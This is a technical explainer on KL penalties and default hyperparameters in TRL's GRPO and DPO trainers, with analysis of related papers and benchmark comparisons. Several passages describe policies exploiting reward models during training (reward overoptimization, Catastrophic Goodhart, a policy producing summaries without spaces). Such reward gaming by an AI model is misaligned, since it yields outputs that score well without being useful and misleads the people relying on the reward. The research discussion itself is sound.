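| Token | Log ratio, in the reward | k2, in the loss | k3, in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| , | −0.052 | +0.066 | +0.079 |
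| he | −0.119 | +0.009 | +0.009 |
| would | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.094 |

The policy gives the comma a lower probability than the reference model does, so the penalties in the loss push that probability back up. The penalty in the reward pushes it down, because the comma led to a continuation that the policy now makes too likely.

Putting the plain log ratio in the loss would be worse. Its derivative is the same for every token, so the penalty would push all three down by 0.2, whatever probabilities the reference model gave them. Averaged over many answers, these pushes cancel out and leave only noise. The log ratio is a good estimate of the divergence, but its derivative can't be used to reduce it.

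*On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL* (2025), by Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos, describes two problems they found in several open-source projects and papers. Differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence doesn't generally give the gradient of the divergence, and treating each token separately gives at best part of that gradient.

k3 is the case that matters most, because TRL and many other libraries use it. Its push on a token is proportional to 1 − exp(−Δ), where the correct push for a single step is proportional to Δ. Close to zero the two are almost equal. They separate as the policy drifts:

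- At a log ratio of 5, where the policy finds a token 148 times as likely as the reference model does, k3 pulls back with a strength of 0.99 instead of 5.
- At a log ratio of −5, it pushes the token up with a strength of 147 instead of 5.

On average, k3 in the loss reduces the divergence measured from the reference model's side. It penalizes the policy heavily for abandoning text the reference model would have written, but only mildly for producing text it would not have written. A policy that exploits a reward model starts to produce text that is extremely unlikely under the reference model, so k3 is the weaker constraint in that case.

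DeepSeek corrected this in its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, by multiplying k3 by ρ, the probability ratio that PPO clips. The derivative of the product has two parts. The part from ρ is proportional to exp(−Δ) − 1 + Δ, and the part from k3 is proportional to 1 − exp(−Δ). They add up to Δ, which gives the correct gradient. This works even at the first update, when ρ is exactly 1, because the derivative of ρ isn't zero.

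*The critical implementation detail of KL loss in GRPO* makes a related objection, arguing that the penalty can't simply be moved from the reward to the loss, especially when the trainer reuses older answers. It also argues that the loss version needs the divergence over the entire vocabulary at each position. Early versions of TRL's PPO trainer had an option to compute this full divergence, though it takes more memory than using only the sampled tokens.

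It is less certain how much any of this changes the finished model. According to Pan, a developer of NVIDIA's NeMo-RL library implemented Tang and Munos's correction in June 2025 but withdrew it when experiments showed no gain. A year later the library adopted the corrected gradient for every run with a penalty. Vedant Shah and colleagues found a clearer effect in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), where they fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some combinations with the wrong gradient made training unstable, and those with the right one did better on tasks both inside and outside the training data. The models in the NVIDIA experiments may have stayed close to their reference models, where all the versions nearly agree. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two findings and explain why the error went unnoticed for so long.

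TRL versions differ in whether they apply DeepSeek's correction by default. Hugging Face's current *GRPO Trainer* page lists it as an option that is off by default. Pan, using data from October 2026, found that TRL applied it whenever β was above zero. Hugging Face may have changed the default in between. Readers therefore can't tell which penalty a paper used from "GRPO with β = 0.04" alone.

### The case for a penalty

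The KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are informative. Most of the answers in the reward model's training data came from the reference model or a similar one. If the policy's outputs become very different from those answers, the reward model has to extrapolate, and training will reinforce outputs that it scores too highly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

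The smaller model's score kept rising during training. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants for a given reward model. The first term is the gain from optimising. The second grows faster and eventually outweighs it, with the peak at log d = a/b − 1. If a is three times b, for example, the gold score is highest at a divergence of about 55, and every further step makes the answers worse while the training curve still looks good.

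So distance matters, as the argument for the penalty predicts. But in the same paper, the researchers found that varying β did not change the gold score at any given divergence. A larger β only made the policy stop at a smaller divergence, which a user can also achieve by ending the run earlier. They warned that this result might be sensitive to other settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

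In their setup, the KL penalty slowed the policy's divergence from the initial model but didn't lead to better policies at the same distance. That makes it useful to someone who isn't monitoring the divergence or can't tell when to stop training.

Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) whether a small divergence is enough to keep a policy safe from reward errors. Their answer depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Suppose some useless answer has a probability of one in 100 million under the reference model, and the policy raises it to 1%. This costs a divergence of only 0.13, because the policy hardly changes 99% of its behaviour. What it gains depends on the error at that level of rarity:

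| How the errors are distributed | Error on a one-in-100-million answer | Gain in average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light tail (exponential) | 18 | 0.18 |
| Heavy tail (chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x²) | 10,000 | 100 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can do even better by producing rarer answers. A one-in-a-trillion answer has an error of 1 million. Producing it one time in a thousand raises the average reward by 1,000 and adds a divergence of only 0.02. The gain grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no positive β rules out such a policy, even though its answers are no more useful than the reference model's.

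When the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, the paper proves instead that relaxing the penalty leads to policies with higher true quality. The researchers searched for extreme scores in open reward models and found results consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but it depends on the independence assumption, which a reward model that favors long or flattering answers violates. The researchers also warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

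In the 2024 study, the KL penalty did not stop the policy from writing summaries without spaces. With a β of 0.05, a KL divergence of 85 subtracted 4.25 points from the policy's reward, but the reward model overrated these summaries by enough to offset the penalty.

### How TRL's value went from 0.04 to 0

TRL users could always set the KL coefficient β to zero, but until February 2025 this saved no memory or time because the trainer still loaded the reference model. *GRPO* (ingambe, 2025), a code change proposed by a TRL user, made the trainer skip the reference model when β is zero. For a 7-billion-parameter model whose answers are checked by a program, this saves 14 of about 126 gigabytes of memory, plus the time needed to run the reference model on every answer.

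The discussion under the proposal is a rare record of a library's maintainers questioning a setting. Quentin Gallouédec, who wrote TRL's GRPO trainer, asked for any reference suggesting that training without the penalty gives good results. The contributor, ingambe, replied with a 15-minute run in which a small model learned to write answers of about 20 characters. Gallouédec answered that the reward was "definitely not the metric to monitor", since it would rise anyway, and asked for a long run on a real task and a check of the generated text. ingambe lacked the hardware for that and instead trained a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Another maintainer approved the change for cases with little training data, where the policy is unlikely to move far. Gallouédec merged it on 18 February.

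Ten days later, a different user traced exploding gradients in long runs to a β of zero and found that 0.001 was enough to prevent them. Gallouédec recalled his earlier doubts, and the two agreed on a sentence for the documentation warning that training without the penalty might be numerically unstable in long runs.

In April 2025, users still had to choose to set the KL coefficient β to zero. A copy of Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page from that month, when 0.16.1 was the latest release, does not describe zero as the default. The default changed later, probably by the summer. The current description of β lists lower memory use and faster training as benefits of zero, but it includes no warning about long runs.

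Hugging Face justifies the new default by citing "several recent studies" that it says have shown the KL term isn't essential for GRPO. It names three, all from early 2025, which tested different things.

- Open-Reasoner-Zero compared training with and without the penalty and did best without. It used PPO, however, and not GRPO.
- DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Its step-by-step comparison of changes does not include this one.
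- *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, the source of the variant known as Dr. GRPO, reasoned from the purpose of the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near its training data, but a program that checks answers is accurate everywhere, so the policy can go where it likes.

All three trained on problems with checkable answers. The Dr. GRPO paper states the condition under which its argument holds, but a library's default applies whether or not that condition is met. TRL's GRPO trainer accepts either a learned reward model or a checking program. The class example in the documentation for version 0.14.0 loads a learned reward model called RM-Gemma-2B, and β defaulted to 0.04 in that version, whereas the same code today runs without a penalty.

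The default spread to other tools, including Unsloth, whose *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also gives zero. For a time, Unsloth also forced β to zero for anyone who selected the DAPO loss, whatever value they had entered. *Do not force set beta to 0 for DAPO*, a November 2025 code change by the contributor Datta0, replaced this override with a warning. Before then, a user who selected the DAPO loss could have set β to 0.04 in a script and reported that value in a paper, but trained with no KL penalty.

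Turning off the penalty in TRL also turns off logging of the KL divergence, because computing it requires the reference model. Lambert says practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. If Gao and colleagues are right that stopping early has the same effect as a penalty, someone training without a penalty needs the curve even more. Open-instruct can log the divergence with β at zero, as it did in a run of about a million answers that Lambert shows.

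The loss curve is no substitute for a KL curve. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user asked why the reported loss stayed at zero while the model was clearly learning. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so with one update per batch they cancel in the reported loss, though not in the gradient, and only β times the KL divergence remains. Under the old default, newcomers therefore saw the loss rise during successful training as the divergence grew. The new default sets β to zero, which removes that signal too.

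### Whether the mathematics results carry over

For tasks with checkable answers, the evidence mostly supports removing the KL penalty. Lambert reports that it is disappearing from recipes for agents, which are models that use tools over many turns. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, an agent for computer terminals that Lambert co-developed, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

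Removing the KL penalty may work partly because reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the starting model without it. A study by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that among the many policies that solve a new task, training on the model's own answers tends to find ones that diverge little from the starting model. The divergence on the new task also predicted how much of its old abilities a model lost, with an R² of 0.96.

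Whether to remove the penalty is unsettled even for mathematics and programming. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) kept it while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *ProRL* argues that the experiments in favour of removal mostly started from base models, which have had no fine-tuning and have to change a lot to become useful. NVIDIA's model could already reason when training began, and NVIDIA found that the penalty helped it train stably and keep improving. TRL's quick-start example also starts with a model that has already had instruction training, so its users may be closer to NVIDIA's situation than to Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

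For learned rewards, most of the evidence is against removing the penalty. In the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, which ran for 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used preference-based reward models only in the final 400 because it found that more steps with those rewards could lead the policy to exploit them. Its β of 0.001 was too small to restrain the policy much, and it limited the exploitation by stopping early, as Gao and colleagues' result would suggest. DeepSeek's V3.2 report says more directly that different domains benefit from penalties of different strengths, which a single default can't provide, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

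The best counterexample is Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained without a penalty towards a fixed reference model, even though part of the training relied on the model's own judgements, for tasks such as creative writing that no program can check. But K2's training objective still keeps the policy near the version that generated the current batch. Lambert sees this as the general direction, with developers increasingly measuring distance from the policy that generated the answers. This protects against unstable updates but does less to prevent a slow drift into text that a reward model misjudges, because small changes can add up to a large one.

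Clipping doesn't restrain the policy under TRL's default settings either, because they make only one update per batch and clipping never takes effect. A newcomer who trains on a learned reward with these settings has no KL penalty and no KL curve, and relies on the policy's own tendency to stay close to the starting model.

None of the three papers behind the default tested a learned reward, and the studies of learned rewards that varied β, such as Gao and colleagues', predate GRPO. In Hugging Face's TRL library, the RLOO trainer handles the same reward models as the GRPO trainer but still subtracts a penalty by default, with a β of 0.05. Someone who switches between the two trainers to compare the methods, and changes no other settings, is also comparing training with a penalty to training without one.

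## The DPO trainer and its default β

A user can turn off the KL penalty in TRL's GRPO trainer by setting β to zero, but the same setting in the DPO trainer would stop the model from learning. In the DPO loss, β multiplies the difference between the two answers in a pair, so at zero every pair has the same loss whatever the policy does. The DPO trainer therefore needs a positive β, and TRL's default is 0.1.

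### From the penalised reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same goal as PPO with a KL penalty. For each prompt x, the policy π should maximise the average, over its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this goal into a loss on preference pairs. They begin with the best policy, which the last section described in words:

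π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r turns the average to maximise into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π\*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other policy does better.

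Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), which cancels. Write Δ for the log ratio of a whole answer, meaning the sum of its tokens' log ratios. The reward model's loss then becomes

loss = −log σ( β × (Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)) )

The trainer can minimise this by adjusting the policy directly. Comparing answers to the same prompt was only a convention for reward models, but DPO requires it, because otherwise Z(x) would not cancel.

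Suppose the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 1 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1, so the gap between the log ratios is 2. The table shows, for three values of β, the loss at this gap and the gap at which the implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred reaches 73%.

| β | Predicted preference at a gap of 2 | Loss at a gap of 2 | Gap needed for 73% |
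| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.68 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.60 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.31 | 2 |

A gap of 10 means the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have risen about 22,000-fold since training began. With a β of 0.5, a 7-fold rise is enough. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in PPO.

A larger β also has the opposite effect early in training. The gradient pushes each pair apart with a strength of β times one minus the predicted preference. Every prediction starts at 50%, so a β of 0.5 initially pushes five times as hard as a β of 0.1. With the larger β, the push also fades sooner, falling to half its initial strength at a gap of 2.2 instead of 11. Optimisers such as Adam cancel much of the difference in initial strength, but not in how quickly the push fades.

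Rafailov and colleagues showed why this fading matters when they tried unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without such weighting. In summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

### What the derivation keeps and drops

DPO keeps the KL term, the fixed reference model, and the Bradley-Terry model with the weaknesses described earlier. It drops the separate reward model and all sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that dropping the reward model does not, in theory, limit which preferences can be represented. For any reward function, there is a policy whose log ratios, multiplied by β, represent the same preferences, as long as the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability.

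Dropping the sampling is a bigger change. PPO measures its KL penalty on answers the policy has just written, so the penalty rises when the policy starts writing strange text. DPO computes log ratios only for the answers in its dataset, and its loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Log ratios of −1 and −3 give the same loss as +1 and −1, although in the first case the chosen answer has also become less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not be in the data. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected answers less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

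Rafailov and colleagues tried to keep the dataset close to the reference model. Where possible, their reference was the supervised model that had written the answers, or one much like it. No such model was available for Anthropic's HH dialogues, so they first fine-tuned a Pythia model on the chosen answers and used that as the reference. TRL leaves this step to the user. If the user names no reference model, the trainer uses the starting model. The quick-start example trains Qwen3-0.6B on UltraFeedback, which predates the model, so the reference model cannot have written any of the answers.

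### From an appendix to a default

The value 0.1 comes from the DPO paper's implementation appendix, which gives it for all experiments "unless noted otherwise". The exception is summarising Reddit posts, where β was 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues tried four values, from 0.05 to 5, in a small film-review experiment to trace how reward rises with distance from the reference model. They write that they "did not meaningfully tune" β for the larger tasks and that DPO might do better than their results suggest.

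Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists TRL settings for reproducing published methods, attributes both the β of 0.1 and the learning rate of 1e-6 to that appendix. Both are also the current defaults of TRL's DPO trainer. The other settings in the appendix didn't become defaults.

| Setting | DPO paper | TRL, current default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β | 0.1, or 0.5 for Reddit summaries | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
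| Warm-up of the learning rate | 150 steps | none |
| Batch size | 64 pairs | 8 pairs per GPU |
| Optimiser | RMSprop | AdamW |

A newcomer with one GPU therefore trains with the paper's learning rate, 1e-6, but an eighth of its batch size. The general trainer that the DPO trainer builds on defaults to 5e-5, 50 times higher, so Hugging Face chose the lower rate deliberately. It recommends about 1e-5 for training adapters, which are small sets of added weights that save memory. But its first code example for adapters doesn't set a learning rate, so anyone who copies it trains at a tenth of the recommended rate.

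Other libraries use the same defaults, including EasyDeL, which sets β to 0.1 and the learning rate to 1e-6. The chipmaker Cerebras cites TRL's trainer as the source of its DPO loss code in a code comment.

Settings also spread through published recipes. Kashif Rasul, who contributed the DPO trainer to TRL, also co-authored Zephyr, a 2023 chat model that many people used as a template, and Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook collects such recipes. According to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski et al., 2026), developers tuned these recipes for a particular model and dataset, and others generally reused the settings for related models and experiments.

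Some researchers kept β at 0.1 while knowing that the choice mattered. *3D-Properties* (2024), a study of DPO's weaknesses, calls β the algorithm's most sensitive parameter and in the next sentence adopts the value from the original DPO paper. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) refers to 0.1 as "the standard DPO default".

### What changed when researchers varied the settings

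The legal study is one of several that tested the default β of 0.1 on a narrow task, and the default did well there. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 70.1% at a β of 0.01, 71.8% at 0.05, 73.7% at 0.1 and 72.9% at 0.2. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of a later version varied by about 0.6 points, so the results are evidence that 0.1 is better than 0.01 but only weak evidence that it is better than 0.2.

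Other studies found slightly different best values. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) got its best results at 0.2 on a paraphrase recognition task. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025), which trained a model on nursing notes, found 0.05 best. Its measure of prediction error was 13.98 at 0.05 and 14.12 at 0.1, a tiny difference compared with the spread of about 2.9 it reports for each.

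The two studies give opposite explanations for why a larger β did worse. The clinical study suggests that it held the model too close to the reference, while the paraphrase study suggests that it made the updates too aggressive. Either could be true, since a larger β pushes the model harder at first but stops sooner. Neither study tested its explanation, and together they give contradictory advice on which way to adjust β.

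Mahadik and colleagues found much larger effects on general chat. They used TRL to train Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each size with all nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β, and tried further combinations where the results looked promising. The experiments took almost 12,000 GPU hours, including evaluations and some extra Llama runs.

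At 4 billion parameters, the best combination was 295 points ahead of the worst in Elo, a rating computed from wins in paired comparisons. That lead equals a win rate of about 84%. DPO itself gained 176 points over the supervised model it started from, or a 73% win rate. The worst combinations ended up below the supervised model, so someone who tried only one of those could have concluded that DPO does harm.

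A β of 0.01 gave the best average across all the benchmarks at every model size. It was the lowest value in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower. The results suggest that TRL's default of 0.1 was too high for these models and data, though the shared grid stopped at 0.04 and so didn't test 0.1 directly.

The best settings didn't carry over reliably to other data or model sizes. When the researchers repeated the nine combinations with UltraFeedback, the one that had done best on the first dataset came last for the two largest models. The combination that was best at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion, so people with little compute can't count on finding good settings on a small model and using them on a larger one.

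Validation loss, the usual quick guide, did not help either. At the smallest size, the combination with the lowest validation loss had the worst chat results. Part of the reason is that a lower loss may only reflect a larger β. In the worked example, the same policy has a loss of 0.60 at a β of 0.1 and 0.31 at a β of 0.5. Short trial runs were more useful. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations correlated with their final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on size. Mahadik and colleagues advise treating inherited settings as "a starting point for a small target-specific search, not as a default". They ran each combination with only one random seed, so some of the differences between neighbouring settings are probably noise.

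TRL's learning rate of 1e-6 looks less out of place. In this study, the best rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 4e-7 on chat benchmarks and 2e-6 on tests with fixed answers, so the default lies between the two. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) swept β and the learning rate separately for each method, and its Llama runs with DPO got steadily worse as the learning rate fell from 1e-6 to 5e-7.

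Researchers have also questioned the fixed reference model. TR-DPO, a 2024 variant, regularly moves the reference towards the current policy. Its reported gains over DPO reach 19% with GPT-4 as the judge. TRL offers this as an option, which is off by default. When the option is on, the default interval between updates is 512 steps in TRL and 64 in EasyDeL.

### DPO against PPO in 2023 and 2024

Library settings contributed to DPO's early reputation, because some of the PPO baselines came from libraries. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tested one version of PPO with TRL's settings and another with normalised rewards, further tuning and 1,024 answers per step. DPO earned more reward than either version at every distance from the reference model.

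For dialogue, the DPO paper first tried a PPO model that CarperAI's trlX project had published with its examples. No prompt or sampling temperature it tried made this model beat a base Pythia model less than half its size. The paper therefore compared DPO with a stand-in for PPO that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well. This is a respectable result for DPO, but it is weak evidence of what a well-tuned PPO run would have achieved on the same dialogues.

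The fairest comparison was on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. DPO used an untuned β of 0.5.

Two 2024 studies favoured PPO over DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better on dialogue and programming once they had improved its implementation, for example with larger batches. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues found that PPO was usually somewhat ahead on the same data, but that better preference data made more difference than the choice of algorithm. Neither study provided much evidence about the many DPO variants appearing at the time.

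### The March 2026 comparison of 20 variants

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares those variants. Li put 51 training methods into one code base, so that runs with different losses would share everything else, and ran about 240 experiments for roughly $700 of GPU time. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the preference pairs came from the models' own answers to its training problems. Runs were short, about 150 updates according to the listed settings, and DPO used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6.

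For the central experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 methods, using five random seeds for each. One method was plain DPO, and Li compared the other 19 with it. If none of them differed from DPO, 19 independent tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would still have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, and counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.0026.

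| Method | Correct answers | Difference from DPO | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8% | −4.0 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

The table omits 12 methods that fall between IPO and β-DPO. None of the variants beat DPO by Li's standard. Only SimPO's difference from DPO passed the threshold, and SimPO was worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that researchers should spend less effort on new losses.

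The study found no proof that any of the variants is better than DPO, but this doesn't show that they are equal, because the experiment could only have detected large gains. ORPO's four-point lead was not statistically significant. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, which Li equates with 0.8 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, five runs per method give only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations at the ordinary 5% threshold, before the correction.

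A default also caused a problem with the seeds. PyTorch's component for distributing data across GPUs shuffles with a seed of 0 unless the program passes another, and Li's code didn't pass one. Runs with different seeds therefore saw the data in the same order and often produced identical models. Li discovered this afterwards, reported it and repeated the runs for five methods at 1.5 billion parameters. In the repeated runs, the weakest IPO model scored 52.0% and the strongest DPO model 49.6%. Three runs per method are hardly conclusive, but the results don't suggest that the choice of loss is irrelevant. For the 20-method experiment, Li reports that 12 methods reached exactly the same final loss with all five seeds, yet lists a spread in accuracy for every method. These statements are hard to reconcile, which casts some doubt on the p-values.

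Li also compared fewer methods across all four sizes. GRPO here is the standard version, without a KL penalty. Dashes mark combinations that Li didn't run.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
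| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |

GRPO was the best method at 1.5 billion parameters, but Li ran it only at the two smallest sizes. Among the other methods, SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes but first at 7 billion parameters, while supervised training ranked first at 1.5 and 3 billion but last at 7 billion. Li trained the largest models with adapters only, which could have caused the reversal, so Li also tried adapters at 3 billion parameters. The order there did not change.

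The last column suggests another explanation for much of the reversal, the format of the models' answers, as Li partly acknowledges. The main scoring accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while the lenient scoring takes the last number in the text. Under lenient scoring, DPO comes first at 7 billion parameters and SimPO fourth out of five. Format also explains the very low scores at 3 billion parameters, since that model got 62.9% under lenient scoring before training. The 7-billion-parameter results also come from before the seed repair, so they amount to one run per method.

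On other tests, the choice of method made almost no difference. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods whose scores spanned 19 points on GSM8K were within 0.6 points of one another on MATH, a harder set of problems. Depending on the test, a paper could report a large gain or almost none from the same models.

### Gains over DPO or over its default settings

SimPO's failure at small sizes shows how much a comparison can depend on β. SimPO has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and trains the model to favor the chosen one by a margin γ. Li writes that the variants ran with their published default settings, but Li's table of settings gives SimPO a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. Hugging Face lists a β of 2.5 and a γ of 1.375 from the SimPO paper.

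A β of 0.1 has a much weaker effect in SimPO than in DPO, because DPO multiplies β by a sum over the whole answer, which can easily reach 10 or more, while SimPO multiplies it by a far smaller per-token average. With SimPO's published settings, the chosen answer meets the margin when its average log-probability is 0.55 higher than the rejected answer's. With Li's settings, it has to be 5 higher, a gap that almost no pair of readable answers can reach. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart at nearly full strength, much like the unlikelihood training that produced strings of "when". This may be why SimPO did so badly at small sizes, although the same settings did no such damage at 7 billion parameters. Confirming it would require a run with SimPO's published β.

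TRL makes the same mistake easy to repeat. Its DPO trainer offers more than a dozen losses, and users can switch between them by changing one word, but β stays at 0.1 unless they change it too. According to Hugging Face's index, the SPPO paper used 0.001, the NCA, BCO and AOT papers used 0.01, and the DiscoPOP paper used 0.05. In IPO, β sets a target for the gap between the log ratios, and the default β makes that target 5. A newcomer who runs each loss once at the default β and ranks the results is testing some of them at 10 or 100 times their published β.

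The opposite bias arises when researchers tune their own method and leave DPO at 0.1. If the choice of settings can add 295 Elo points and DPO itself 176, a new loss could appear to beat DPO without contributing anything. *β-DPO* (2024) reported that adjusting β during training beat a fixed β on Anthropic's dialogues. In Li's experiment, the method did no better than plain DPO, and possibly worse. This is what one would expect if the original gain depended on the settings, but it doesn't refute the original result, because Li used a different task and didn't tune the method.

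Careful researchers avoid this by tuning the baseline. The SimPO paper did this in 2024, and *Pre-DPO* (2025) based its search on SimPO's. *Pre-DPO* tried seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, and 12 combinations of settings for SimPO. It then tried four more learning rates with the two best settings for each method. Its own method, which uses a better-informed reference model, generally needed a larger β than DPO did, so using the same β for both would have put one at a disadvantage. A method that beats a baseline tuned this way has improved on DPO itself, at least for that model and dataset.

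If a paper tests DPO only at a β of 0.1, a gain over it shows only that the new method beats the default. The method may also beat a tuned DPO, but the comparison can't show that. Nobody has retuned the baselines paper by paper, so it is unknown how many published gains are of this kind. Li's experiment doesn't settle this, since it tuned neither DPO nor the variants. Li compares the result to a 2018 study by Mario Lucic and colleagues, who found that most variants of GANs, a method for generating images, were no better than the original. But they had first searched extensively for good settings for every variant, which is why their result was so damaging to the variants.

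There is a reasonable case for using 0.1 anyway. If every paper uses the same β, readers can compare results across papers without wondering who tuned it more, and researchers can't favour their own method by tuning it more than the baseline. Small groups also can't afford searches. Li argues that running methods with their default settings reflects how practitioners use them, and that is the relevant comparison for someone choosing a trainer to run once.

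A shared β makes DPO results easier to reproduce, but it can favour DPO more in some comparisons than in others. The best value changes with the data and possibly with the size of the model, and β isn't the same quantity in different losses. A shared search budget would be fairer. If every method gets the same number of short trial runs, readers still know how much each one was tuned, and Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that stopping those runs at 30% of training would usually be enough to rule out the worst settings.

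## Loss averaging and the generation engine as unnoticed choices

DPO's β is a setting in TRL's configuration, so even users who never think about it can find it. But the GRPO trainer in TRL 0.14.0 had no setting for how to average per-token losses, or for what to do when the generation engine and the training program assign different probabilities to the same token.

### Three ways to average the same losses

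PPO and GRPO compute a loss for every token, and the trainer has to combine these losses into one number before it can update the policy. Take a group of G answers to one prompt, where answer i has n(i) tokens and ℓ(i,t) is the loss on its token t. DeepSeek's original GRPO formula averages within each response and then over the responses:

loss = (1/G) × Σᵢ [ (1/n(i)) × Σₜ ℓ(i,t) ]

DAPO averages over all tokens in the group:

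loss = (1/Σᵢ n(i)) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(i,t)

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, where L is usually the maximum length of an answer:

loss = (1/(G × L)) × Σᵢ Σₜ ℓ(i,t)

Suppose the group has two correct answers of 45 tokens each and two wrong ones of 10 and 100 tokens. Both wrong answers have an advantage of −1, and L is 100. The table shows how strongly each method penalizes the wrong answers.

| Averaging | Each token, 10-token answer | Each token, 100-token answer | Whole 10-token answer | Whole 100-token answer |
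| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within each response | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Over all tokens | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Division by a constant | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Averaging the loss within each response gives a 10-token answer and a 100-token answer the same total weight, so each token of a wrong long answer is penalised a tenth as much as each token of a wrong short one. REINFORCE gives every token the full credit, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing by length changes the goal of training from the highest average advantage to the highest average advantage per token. With a baseline of 0.5, a wrong answer then counts as −0.05 at 10 tokens and −0.005 at 100, so a policy that can't find the right answer can still improve on this objective by making its wrong answers longer.

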